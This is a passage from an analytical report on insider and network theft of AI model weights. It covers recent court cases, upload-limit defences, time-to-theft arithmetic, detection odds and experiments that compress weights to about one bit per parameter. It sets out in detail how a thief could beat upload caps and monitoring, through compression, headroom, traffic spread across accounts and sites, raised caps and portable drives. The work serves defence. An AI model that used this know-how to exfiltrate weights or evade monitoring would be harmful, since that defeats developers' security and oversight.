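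On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today puts the fine at $25,000. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

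The Ding case is weak evidence that file size protects weights. Ding wanted to build computing infrastructure, and he could not have learned how from a finished model. He would probably have taken the same documents even if Google's models had been small enough to email.

### xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li

Li was one of roughly the first 20 engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped develop and train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against him alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential material from his company laptop to storage he controlled. He received, the same day, the last of about $7 million for his xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

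xAI's account of the copying gives no volume and doesn't say that Li took model weights, though the company said it was still investigating the full extent. A trade-secret lawyer's commentary, Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, summarises the allegation as an upload of xAI's entire source code base to a personal cloud account. It adds that the code for a frontier model runs to millions of lines. At 40 characters a line, ten million lines take up only 400 MB, so even a complete code base could be thousands of times smaller than the model it produced. (Code repositories sometimes hold bulky data files as well, which would raise the figure.)

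xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent exfiltration. If so, the software recorded the transfer but did not stop it, and 17 days passed before anyone at xAI acted on the record. Li's last day at the company had been 1 August. Reviewing logs every few weeks can help a company sue a former employee, but it comes too late to keep a secret. It could also come too late to stop the copying of a large file, since an upload at a steady 1.1 MB per second would transfer all of Kimi K3 in 17 days.

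xAI alleges that Li, with his lawyer present, admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken files and tried to hide it. In June 2026 Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that he denied wrongdoing and that xAI's suit against him was continuing separately. The published reports mention no verdict or judgment on whether he stole anything.

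In September 2025, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its confidential information, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer worried that complying might incriminate his client in a potential criminal case. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and Li never worked there.

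xAI also sued OpenAI, saying that it had encouraged Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to bring secrets with them. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 with permission to try again, and for good in June. In the February ruling, which Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* quotes, she wrote that the two men had transferred source code onto their personal devices. That sounds like a finding, but at this stage of a lawsuit a judge takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true and asks whether they would be enough to win. Lin decided that they were not enough against OpenAI. She did not decide whether Li or Fraiture had done what xAI said.

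### The recording device at OpenAI

The most recent case involved an audio recorder rather than a copied file. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found the recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

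Alfozan had no authority to enter the room. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports from the criminal complaint that the room had no camera when the device was placed there, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed him near the room almost a dozen times in September. OpenAI then added a camera, which the FBI says recorded him checking behind the television. Staff also found a similar recorder in an unattended bag that held his identification.

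OpenAI told reporters that it had "no indications" at the time that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or exfiltrated model weights, source code or customer data. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) shortens this to say that he took none of these things, which is a stronger claim. A company can have no indication of a theft because none happened or because its logs didn't record it, and the FBI was still investigating.

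The charge carries up to five years in prison. By mid-October, no plea from Alfozan had been reported, prosecutors had not alleged a motive in the material they released, and nobody had accused a foreign government of directing him. A hearing was scheduled for 19 October. The device's contents were encrypted, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether it captured anything useful.

Upload limits would have been irrelevant here. Speech compressed to 32 kilobits per second takes up about 14 MB an hour, so a month of eight-hour working days comes to less than 3 GB, and none of it has to pass through the company's network. The recorder was plugged into a television's USB port, which a removable-media ban covering staff computers and servers would probably miss. Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*) that AI companies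 need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. In this case, those controls would have to cover physical access to meeting rooms.

### No confirmed theft of a closed model's weights

None of the 2026 reports on Ding, Li and Alfozan describes a confirmed insider theft of a closed frontier model's weights. These are only a few prominent cases, and there could be thefts that received less publicity or that companies have not disclosed.

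The way each incident came to light affects how much the absence of a known theft is worth.

| Case | Material | Size | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights of four models | About 235 GB | The leaker published them |
| Miqu, 2024 | Quantised weights of one model | About 49 GB for the largest version | The leaker published them |
| Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Technical documents | Roughly 200 MB, estimated from the page count | Google searched its logs about 19 months after the first upload |
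| Li, xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Source code | No figure in xAI's account | xAI reviewed its logs 17 days later |
| Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | Conversations | Unknown | Staff found the device after about two days |

Both leaks of weights are public knowledge because someone put the files where anyone could find them. A thief working for a rival or a state would have good reason to keep quiet, and outsiders would have trouble detecting the theft. Beck Reed Riden's commentary explains that it is hard to show that stolen material shaped a competitor's model, because even the builders can't fully trace what produced a given ability. Running a stolen model on private servers would leave even less for outsiders to notice, so the theft might never become known unless the developer found evidence of it in its own logs.

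Strong controls could also explain the absence of weights from these cases. If they were the main reason, we would expect some failed attempts, but no published case describes a company catching an insider trying to copy closed weights. Companies may not announce such attempts. According to prosecutors and xAI, the controls at Google and xAI did not prevent transfers of smaller files, but weights may be better protected than an engineer's documents.

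It is also possible that few insiders want the weights. An engineer moving to another leading developer has little use for the old employer's model, because the new employer could hardly sell it as its own. Code and methods are more useful, since they might help the new employer build its next model. A state or criminal group may want the model itself, but it has to find an insider willing to take it.

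The number of cases is too small to settle the matter. Suppose that six companies had closed models worth stealing throughout 2023 to 2026, which makes 24 company-years. If each company had a 12% chance of losing its weights to an insider in any year, the chance of seeing no thefts at all would be:

0.88^24 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%

Even if every theft came to light, four years without a known theft at six companies would be strong evidence only against rates above about 12% per company per year. If half of all thefts stay hidden, that threshold rises to about 24%, or more than one theft a year across the six companies. The calculation is simplified in assuming six companies and a constant, independent risk. A rate as high as 24% seems unlikely for other reasons, but the lack of known cases doesn't rule it out.

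It is even harder to tell whether file size discouraged anyone. Testing this would require a case in which an insider had access to the weights, wanted them, and either got them out or gave up. Ding didn't need a model for what he was trying to do, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether he or Alfozan could read any weights.

Li's case comes closest to testing whether size protects weights. xAI says his job gave him access to components across its whole technology stack, but so far it has accused him of taking only the code, not the model. Grok 4, at 1.5 TB or more, would not fit on most laptops. The lack of an accusation over the model is consistent with size protecting it, but equally consistent with Li seeing no point in taking Grok when he was moving to OpenAI, which had its own models.

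## Theory: the arithmetic of an upload limit and of slow leakage

No known incident at an AI company involved an attempt to send a closed model past an upload limit, so past cases can't show how well such a limit works. Arithmetic can still show how long a theft over the network would take under a given limit, and what a developer would have to control to make it take months instead of hours.

### Greenblatt's proposal

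Greenblatt's 2024 proposal for Redwood Research rests on a difference in scale. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while a typical text answer fills a few kilobytes. A company that sells answers has to send out a great many small files, but it never needs to send its customers the big one. The proposal works roughly like this:

1. The developer keeps the weights inside one data centre and routes all outgoing data through a few cables.
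2. It works out how much data customers' answers and other necessary traffic add up to.
3. It caps total outgoing data a little above that figure, whatever the data are.
4. Several independent devices count the bytes on the cables. The cables themselves can carry only a low rate, so a full copy would take a long time even if the counting failed.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) illustrates why an upload limit works even against an intruder who controls every server inside. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used and whether or not the defender recognised the attack.

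Greenblatt also listed ways to reduce the necessary traffic, which would allow a lower cap. Customers' prompts travel inward, so they don't count toward the cap. A model's intermediate reasoning can usually stay inside, and so can the rejected drafts when a model writes several answers and returns the best one. Company researchers who use the model heavily could work on computers next to the data centre, behind a second limit. Compressing the answers would reduce the traffic further.

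How low the cap can go depends on how much text a model produces relative to its size. Greenblatt expected the two to be fairly close for a company's best model. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a training budget is best spent on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If customers wanted vastly more tokens than the training data contained, the company would have done better to spend more on training.

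As an example, he imagined GPT-6 writing a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in all. He guessed that the model's weights would take up 100 TB. With very strong compression, to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, so a thief who used every outgoing bit would get only a tenth of the model.

Both halves of that example now look too hopeful. The leading closed models probably take up between one and ten terabytes, not a hundred. And Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). That total seems to include prompts, but if only a tenth of it was output, Google's models were writing the equivalent of those 8 billion books every two and a half months. (Google runs many models, and its best one writes only part of that.)

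Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that an upload limit would fairly cheaply force thieves into physical theft, and about a 60% chance that restricting uploads and compressing answers would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. He said he was not a security expert and had spent perhaps 30 to 50 hours on the idea.

He later called the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers had started to favour smaller models. From the speed of OpenAI's o1-mini, he guessed with very low confidence that it had about 100 billion parameters, which would take up 50 GB at 4 bits each. He didn't change his mind completely, because such models do much of their work in reasoning that users don't need to receive.

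The largest models have grown again since then. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The doubt still applies to the small, cheap models that companies sell alongside their best ones. An upload limit protects these models least, because their files are smaller and they may well send out more text.

### Time to theft

A single formula gives the time a theft takes:

T = S / (L × f)

T is the number of days, S is the size of the stolen file after any compression, and L is the most data that may leave in a day. The usable share, f, is the fraction of permitted outgoing traffic that a thief could use to carry stolen data.

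A model with 1 trillion parameters fills 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter. Under an upload limit of 0.5 TB a day, a thief who could use the entire limit would need 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 days to take it, and one who could use only 1% of the limit would need 400 days. Compressing the weights 16-fold first, from 16 bits per parameter to 1, would shrink them to 125 GB and cut the 400 days to 25. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, achieved roughly that compression on a small model with a modest loss of accuracy.

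Halving either the upload limit or the usable share doubles the time a thief needs to take the file. A thief who halves the file size again cancels that gain.

Nobody could use 100% of the limit for long without attracting attention, because no customer would get an answer in the meantime. A thief who wants to go unnoticed has to fit the stolen data into normal-looking traffic, and customers may complain if the answers get worse. Brown and colleagues estimate how much room that leaves. They assume a service with 100 million daily users, of whom the thief could control at most 0.2% without arousing suspicion, and they assume that at most a tenth of the data sent to those accounts could carry stolen material:

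f = 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

At that share, the 2 TB file would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years, and the 125 GB version would take nearly three and a half years. Both inputs are rough guesses about an outside attacker who has broken into the servers. An employee who helps run the system that looks for suspicious accounts might manage a much larger share.

Delay helps only if someone notices the theft before it is complete. If the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the thief each day, the chance of finishing a theft that takes T days is (1 − p)^T. The table applies this formula, also from Brown and colleagues, to the example above.

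| Usable share and file size | Time needed | Thief finishes if p = 0.1% | If p = 1% | If p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 2 TB | 4 days | 99.6% | 96% | 81% |
| 1%, 2 TB | 400 days | 67% | 2% | Almost never |
| 1%, 125 GB | 25 days | 98% | 78% | 28% |

Brown and colleagues use a 0.1% daily chance of detection because they assume attackers would adjust their activity to keep the risk low. At that rate, even a theft lasting 400 days succeeds two times out of three, so the limit achieves little. At 1% a day, the same limit nearly always prevents theft of the uncompressed file but usually fails to prevent theft of the compressed one.

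The top row is too favorable to the thief because it keeps p fixed, while someone who blocked every customer's answers would probably be detected on the first day. The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out the link between the thief's activity and the chance of detection.

### How much data has to leave

A developer can't set the upload limit below what its customers need, and public estimates of that amount are rough. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a 1 TB model on servers that send out about 1 TB a day. A thief who used the entire limit could take that model in about a day. Roy Rinberg later estimated that OpenAI alone produces about 1 TB of text a day.

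He started from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He converted this to 500 GB, counted half of it as output, and guessed that OpenAI produced four times as much, which gave 1 TB. The conversion is wrong, because at the 2 bytes per token he used, 1 trillion tokens take up 2 TB. Correcting this would raise his answer to 4 TB. But he also thought that output was probably less than half of the total, and a commenter, drawing on OpenRouter's numbers, put it at about 10%. With both corrections the answer is 0.8 TB, close to his original estimate.

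The same commenter estimated that each data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB of text a day, and that a model takes up 1 to 10 TB. Google was processing about 1 quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. A tenth of that, at 2 bytes per token, is about 7 TB a day, or 700 GB for each data centre if there are ten, which is a guess. The commenter then allowed for growth, which a simple extrapolation put at 16-fold over the next eight months. If these ranges are right, a thief who could use one site's whole upload limit would need between two and a half hours and ten days to copy out a model.

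Traffic has grown more slowly than that extrapolation implied. Google's figure for May 2026 was only about three times the July 2025 figure. But growth has continued, at least in Google's traffic from outside developers. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, put that traffic at about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported nearly 32 billion in October.

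OpenRouter handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September, 20 times its volume at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, handled 180 trillion tokens a day by the broad count in Huxiu's *中国日均Token调用量突破500万亿，统计口径与商业价值引发讨论* (2026).

The last column of the table converts these volumes using the commenter's method, assuming that a tenth of the tokens are output and that each output token takes up 2 bytes.

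| Service | Tokens a day | Outgoing text a day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, November 2025 | 1 trillion | 0.2 TB |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 | 20 trillion | 4 TB |
| Google, all products, July 2025 | 33 trillion | 7 TB |
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 107 trillion | 21 TB |
| Google, outside developers only, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 9 TB |
| ByteDance, August 2026 | 180 trillion | 36 TB |

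Any of these figures could be several times too high or too low. Huxiu notes that the token count for a single company can differ almost fourfold depending on what it includes. Ordinary uncompressed text takes up about 4.5 bytes per token, not 2. Still, the busiest companies probably now send out more bytes of text in a day than there are in the weights of most models.

A limit can still be useful, because a company can apply it only to the servers that hold its best model. Pichai described the smaller Flash models as Google's workhorses. If the largest model accounted for 5% of the 21 TB, its servers would send out about 1 TB a day across all sites.

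Traffic also varies over the day, so the limit needs some headroom, which a thief can use without displacing customer traffic. If average traffic is 0.4 TB a day and the limit is 0.5 TB, a thief could use the spare 0.1 TB a day to upload a 2 TB model in 20 days. A developer can keep the headroom small by allowing short bursts but enforcing a strict daily total.

### Several sites, and answers that aren't text

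Large developers serve the same model from several data centres, each with its own copy. If ten sites share 5 TB of traffic a day equally, each has a limit of 0.5 TB a day. A thief at one site would then need at least 4 days to send out a 2 TB model. If all the traffic passed through a single site, 10 hours would be enough.

A thief with access to all ten sites could take a different tenth of the file from each and also finish in 10 hours. Splitting the traffic therefore helps against a technician at one building or partner company, but not against an administrator with rights everywhere. It also leaves ten copies to protect physically. If the other sites have to take over when one fails, each site's limit needs extra headroom.

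Pictures, sound and video make a much bigger difference. Brown and colleagues estimate the data that an average user might receive each day under four patterns of use. In their example, the model has 1.8 trillion parameters, which take up 3.6 TB at 16 bits each, and the thief has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data they receive. The times below follow from their formula.

| What the average user receives daily | Data per user | Time for 3.6 TB | Time after 32-fold compression from 16 bits |
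|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same plus one image | 1.5 MB | 4 months | Under 4 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

One picture a day multiplies the traffic by about 50. The voice estimate is high because it uses a bit rate better suited to music. Speech at 32 kilobits per second would need a quarter as much. The video row describes live conversation with an on-screen character, which the paper calls hypothetical, but customers already make videos with AI. Google launched a model called Omni for this in May 2026, and Pichai said in July that the number of people creating videos in its app each day had risen by 40% since the launch.

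A developer can avoid much of the problem by keeping the language model on servers that send out only text, and using other servers with a looser upload limit to turn that text into speech or pictures. Brown and colleagues suggest this kind of separation. It doesn't help when one model produces the pictures or sound itself, because that model's weights have to sit behind the looser limit.

### Slow leakage and the running total

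Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts into three regimes by speed. A fast theft ends before anyone can intervene, for example because 10,000 servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights at the same time. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives the security team a chance to stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having.

An upload limit mainly rules out fast thefts. A thief can use a lot of the limit for a few days or a little of it for a long time, and monitoring makes the quicker option riskier because heavy use is easier to spot. In Rinberg and colleagues' example, automated checks on the model's answers reduce the usable share of the limit to below 0.5%, which stretches the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200.

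Whether days or weeks are enough time to catch a theft depends on how quickly a company reads its logs. xAI says it took 17 days to discover the copying it accuses Li of, by which point a 25-day theft would be two-thirds complete. Google took about 19 months to find Ding's first uploads, which is longer than the 400 days in the example, so even the uncompressed model would have been copied in full.

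A daily upload limit can't stop slow leakage on its own, because the allowance renews every day. A thief who takes 5 GB a day uses 1% of a 0.5 TB limit and has all 2 TB of the weights after 400 days. The developer also needs to keep a running total of uploads across days.

Adding up all outgoing data wouldn't reveal this theft, because ordinary answers alone would pass 2 TB within about four days. The developer has to count only the data it can't match to a customer's request or some other approved purpose. An alarm set at 100 GB of unexplained traffic would go off on day 20 of the 5 GB-a-day theft, when only 5% of the 2 TB file had gone. But if the thief had compressed the weights to 125 GB, 80% would already be out, so the developer has to set the alarm level according to the smallest useful version of the file. This count would miss stolen data hidden inside genuine answers, which the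 developer could catch only by checking the answers themselves.

Resetting the count of uploaded data with each new model makes sense if the new weights have little in common with the old ones. After a minor update, though, most of the weights may have barely changed, so what a thief had already collected could still be useful.

Greenblatt suggested another measure against piecemeal theft, which is to regularly shuffle the many internal parts of a model whose order is arbitrary. This doesn't affect the model's answers, but pieces taken on different days no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues tested a related method and found that an attacker could recover a usable layer of a small model with little effort, though recovering the whole model seemed much harder. At best, shuffling adds an unknown amount of work for the thief.

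### When a slow theft stops being worthwhile

A stolen model is worth most while the thief can't get anything as good legally. Once a developer releases an equally capable model for anyone to download, a thief who is still copying has little reason to continue. The defender can therefore aim to make copying take longer than open models take to catch up with closed ones.

With a 2 TB model and an upload limit of 0.5 TB a day, making the theft take six months requires keeping the share of the limit a thief can use below about 2.2%, or 1.1% for a year. For the 125 GB version, the figures are 0.14% and 0.07%. Ordinary monitoring may be enough to meet the targets for the 2 TB model. The targets for the 125 GB version are below the 0.5% that Rinberg and colleagues report, so delaying the theft that long would also require a lower limit or better checks.

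Huxiu wrote in August 2026 that recent Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4, had further narrowed the gap in ability with the American frontier. Both have downloadable weights. This fits the view on Schneier on Security that frontier models lose their commercial value within months, but it doesn't establish how many months, which defenders need to know. A six-month delay is more than enough if open models are three months behind and too short if they are a year behind.

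Developers also replace their own models quickly. In July 2026, Pichai said that Google had started training Gemini 4 while Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing. Someone who needed a year to copy a Google model would probably end up with one that Google itself had superseded. (A thief who could start during testing, before the public had access, would gain some of that time back.)

A thief may also want a closed model because it is unusually good at one dangerous task, such as finding flaws in software. The model keeps its value for that task until an open model can match it. Such a model need not be large. Google released a specialised security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July 2026, and Pichai said that it performed comparably to far bigger ones. A smaller file would take less time to upload under the same limit, so the thief might have longer to use it before an open model caught up.

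Stolen weights could also help someone study a model that is still in service and look for ways around its safeguards. They could help with this even if an open model performed as well on tests, as long as the theft finished before the developer retired the stolen model.

A delay of six months to a year would therefore probably deter a thief who wanted to sell access to a stolen model. It is much less certain to deter a state that wants one particular ability, or a patient thief with no deadline.

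### A measured boundary and a thief who stays on the network

The formula applies only to data that crosses one boundary where somebody measures it. Brown and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker is not a physical insider who could copy the weights to a USB drive. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude theft of the hardware, uploads through a developer's laptop, and leaks through indirect signals such as the timing of messages.

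Data centres also carry other traffic, such as remote logins, machine logs and new models going to the sites that serve them. Under a limit of 0.5 TB a day, sending a 2 TB model to another site would use the entire allowance for four days, so the company would have to grant an exception or deliver the weights by hand. Greenblatt preferred to move them physically from a separate training site, which could have a far lower limit because it doesn't have to send answers to customers. At 5 GB a day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 400 days to send out 2 TB.

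An upload limit alone doesn't stop an insider who can get to the hardware, copy the weights to a portable drive and carry it out. Copying 2 TB to a fast drive takes about half an hour, compared with four days over the network. Greenblatt's plan therefore also includes a building with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and a rule that maintenance staff work in groups and watch each other.

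Changing the limit is easier still for anyone with permission to do it. If an administrator raises the cap from 0.5 TB to 50 TB a day, the four-day theft takes just under an hour. Staff who run the network will have ordinary reasons to raise a software cap, such as a busy week or a failure at another site, so a fraudulent request could look much like a genuine one. A cable that physically can't carry more than the cap prevents anyone from raising the limit in software.

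## Experiments: how far weights can be compressed

A thief who shrinks the weights tenfold can upload them in a tenth of the time under the same upload limit. Developers already compress their models by rounding the weights, often to about 4 bits per parameter. A thief can tolerate much more compression, because the stolen file doesn't have to do the same job.

A thief can use compression formats that unpack too slowly for a developer serving customers. The developer's chips read the weights again for every token, so developers choose formats that the hardware can use directly or unpack almost instantly. A stolen file doesn't have to run until it arrives, and the thief can then spend days unpacking it into whatever format runs best. The thief can also repair some of the damage from compression by training the copy further, which should cost far less than training a model from scratch.

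### About one bit per parameter, on small models

In a January 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues tested how much this freedom helps compression. Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with its closest match from a shared table of typical groups. The compressed file contains only the table and a short reference for each group.

The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, open-weight models with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, then trained the smaller one on another 1 billion tokens and the larger one on 50 million. They tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%. For comparison, they also tested AQLM, an established compression method, at the same sizes.

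| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score | MMLU score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 | |
| | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 | |
| | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 10.7-fold | 48.5 | 34.0 |

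(The paper's own table calls the smallest files "low compression" and the largest "high compression". The labels appear to be reversed, so the rows above go by bits per parameter.)

With the new method, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter, while AQLM left it no better than guessing. The larger model lost 22 points even at 1.5 bits, about half of its margin over guessing, and at 2.26 and 3.01 bits the new method was not appreciably better than AQLM.

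That result seems to conflict with the paper's suggestion that larger models may be easier to compress, but the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of retraining. The smaller model got about 0.67 tokens of further training per parameter, nearly a hundred times as much as the larger model's 0.007.

The amount of repair needed affects the cost of a real theft. At 0.67 tokens per parameter, repairing a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would take 1.2 trillion tokens, which a state or a large company could manage but a lone employee could not. Larger models may need proportionally less repair, but nobody has shown that for compression this severe. Brown and colleagues account for this expense by defining success to require that the thief's total computing bill stay below some fraction of the cost of training the model.

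MMLU scores also understate the damage. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely candidates the model has for the next token. On ordinary web text, the smaller model's perplexity rose from about 27 to 40 at 1.15 bits, and to about 72 at 0.58 bits.

### The claims of 100-fold and 160-fold compression

An earlier workshop version by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed up to 16-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". The 2026 paper raised this to between 16-fold and 100-fold. Compressing 16-bit weights 100-fold leaves 0.16 bits per parameter, far below 0.58 bits, the lowest size with an MMLU score.

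Brown and colleagues suggest that even greater compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, down to 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160-fold compression. They base this on weight error, the average difference between the compressed numbers and the originals. They didn't run full tests of ability on Llama 3 because they lacked the computing power. Weight error is a poor substitute for those tests, since a small average error can still ruin a model if it falls on the weights that matter most.

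Their own results on other models give some reason for doubt. The performance of Pythia-70m, a tiny model with 70 million parameters, got sharply worse when its file was compressed below about 0.5 to 0.6 bits per parameter. The pattern was less clear for larger Pythia models.

There is better evidence that a 70-billion-parameter model can keep most of its accuracy at about 1 bit per weight. In *HBLLM* (2025), such a model averaged 70.0 on a set of accuracy tests at 1.08 bits per weight, against 73.0 uncompressed, but its perplexity on one collection of text rose by 45%, from 3.32 to 4.82. Compression to 1.08 bits is about 15-fold, so this result supports only the bottom of the claimed range.

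Compressing weights to less than 1 bit each is possible in principle. *ShamAN-Q* (2026) describes 4-bit compression as well established and 2-bit as maturing, but notes that anything under 1 bit needs a different structure, because a format that stores each weight separately must use at least one bit per weight. Storing weights in groups avoids this limit. *BTC-LLM* (2025) does so and reports better results at 0.9 bits than existing methods got at 2. None of this work comes close to 0.1 bits per weight.

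### What compression does to the odds of a theft

In Brown and colleagues' example of a 3.6 TB model, the thief can use a tenth of the text sent to 200,000 accounts:

200,000 × 30 KB × 0.1 = 600 MB a day

The table applies that rate to several levels of compression, up to the paper's 32-fold (0.5 bits per parameter), and gives the chance that the thief finishes undetected at each level.

| Bits per parameter | File size | Days needed | Thief finishes if daily chance of detection is 0.1% | If it is 1% |
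|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 TB | 6,000 | 0.2% | Almost never |
| 4.5 | 1 TB | 1,690 | 18% | Almost never |
| 2 | 450 GB | 750 | 47% | 0.05% |
| 1.15 | 259 GB | 431 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 112.5 GB | 188 | 83% | 15% |

At the paper's 0.1% daily chance of detection, compression turns a theft that would almost certainly fail into one that would probably succeed. At 1%, theft usually fails even when the weights are compressed 32-fold. A defender who can't prevent compression can still recover most of the lost protection by detecting thieves sooner.

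If the same accounts also receive one image a day, the theft takes about 118 days instead of 6,000 without compression, and about 4 days instead of 188 with it. Compression then makes less difference at a 0.1% daily chance of detection, because the thief would probably succeed anyway (89% of the time without compression and more than 99% with it). At a 1% daily chance, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 31% to 96%.

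The model in the 32-fold row would be worse than the headline suggests. The nearest compression level with an ability test is 0.58 bits, where Qwen2-1.5B lost 8 points on MMLU and its perplexity almost tripled. The paper describes 32-fold compression as extreme, with performance that is still "nontrivial".

As the paper acknowledges, the example also leaves out the computing needed to compress trillions of parameters on the owner's servers before sending them. That work might itself set off an alarm. The study doesn't cover insiders with portable drives, who have little need for compression.

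### Starting from 4 bits instead of 16

All the "fold" figures are relative to 16 bits per parameter, but many developers now use fewer bits on the servers that handle customer requests. The 1.15-bit version of Qwen2-1.5B is only about 3.5 times smaller than a version served at exactly 4 bits, and 3.9 times smaller than one served at a realistic 4.5 bits.

The thief's final file is the same size either way, so a developer who based a safe upload limit on that size can't relax it. But dividing the published size of a 4-bit model by 16 gives too low an estimate. For Kimi K3, published at 1.56 TB, that calculation gives about 100 GB, while at 1.15 bits its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 400 GB.

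No published test has taken a model of that size down to 1 bit. In the closest evidence, *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) compresses Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI released at about 595 GB. The paper's own method reduces the experts, which hold nearly all of the parameters, from 4.5 bits per weight to 2.75, and the paper compares it with two other methods at 2.13 and 2.25 bits. The three compressed versions kept between 94% and 98% of the original's average score on six general tests. By the formula for file size, they would be about 300 to 380 GB, so even the smallest would be about half the size of the 4-bit release.

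A thief could probably compress a model further than Lee and colleagues did. They wanted a model that runs fast on NVIDIA's chips, which a thief can do without, and they didn't retrain the whole model afterwards. Their results are therefore a cautious estimate of how far a frontier model can shrink. Brown and colleagues' results are a generous estimate, because their model was several hundred times smaller. For a 4-bit frontier model, a further two- to fourfold reduction seems a reasonable planning assumption. A sixteenfold reduction would leave about a quarter of a bit per parameter, and nobody has shown that a model compressed that far is still useful.

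### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy very low precision costs. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) puts much of the disagreement down to how they test the models. (It also finds that storage formats based on clustering similar values, the same general idea that Brown and colleagues use, beat the usual integer formats at very low precision.)

Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, show that how much damage compression appears to do can depend heavily on the test. Working at Microsoft, they built a five-stage method for compressing models to about 2 bits per weight, then left out some stages to see what each one contributed. Across the versions of Qwen3-1.7B they compared, the average score on seven mostly multiple-choice tests stayed between 53.7 and 54.8. But on MATH-500, a set of maths problems that the model has to work through in writing, the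 same versions' scores fell from 43.0 to as low as 28.4, a drop of about a third.

The next table shows results on broad tests and on AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians. The Qwen figures come from Sukthanker and Cameron, including those for 1-bit Bonsai, a version of Qwen3-8B that someone else compressed. The Kimi-K2.5 figures come from Lee and colleagues, who started from the 4-bit release.

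| Model | Bits per parameter | Average on broad tests, before and after | AIME, before and after | Share of AIME score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (1-bit Bonsai) | 1.13 | 70.7 → 62.0 | 71.2 → 12.6 | 18% |
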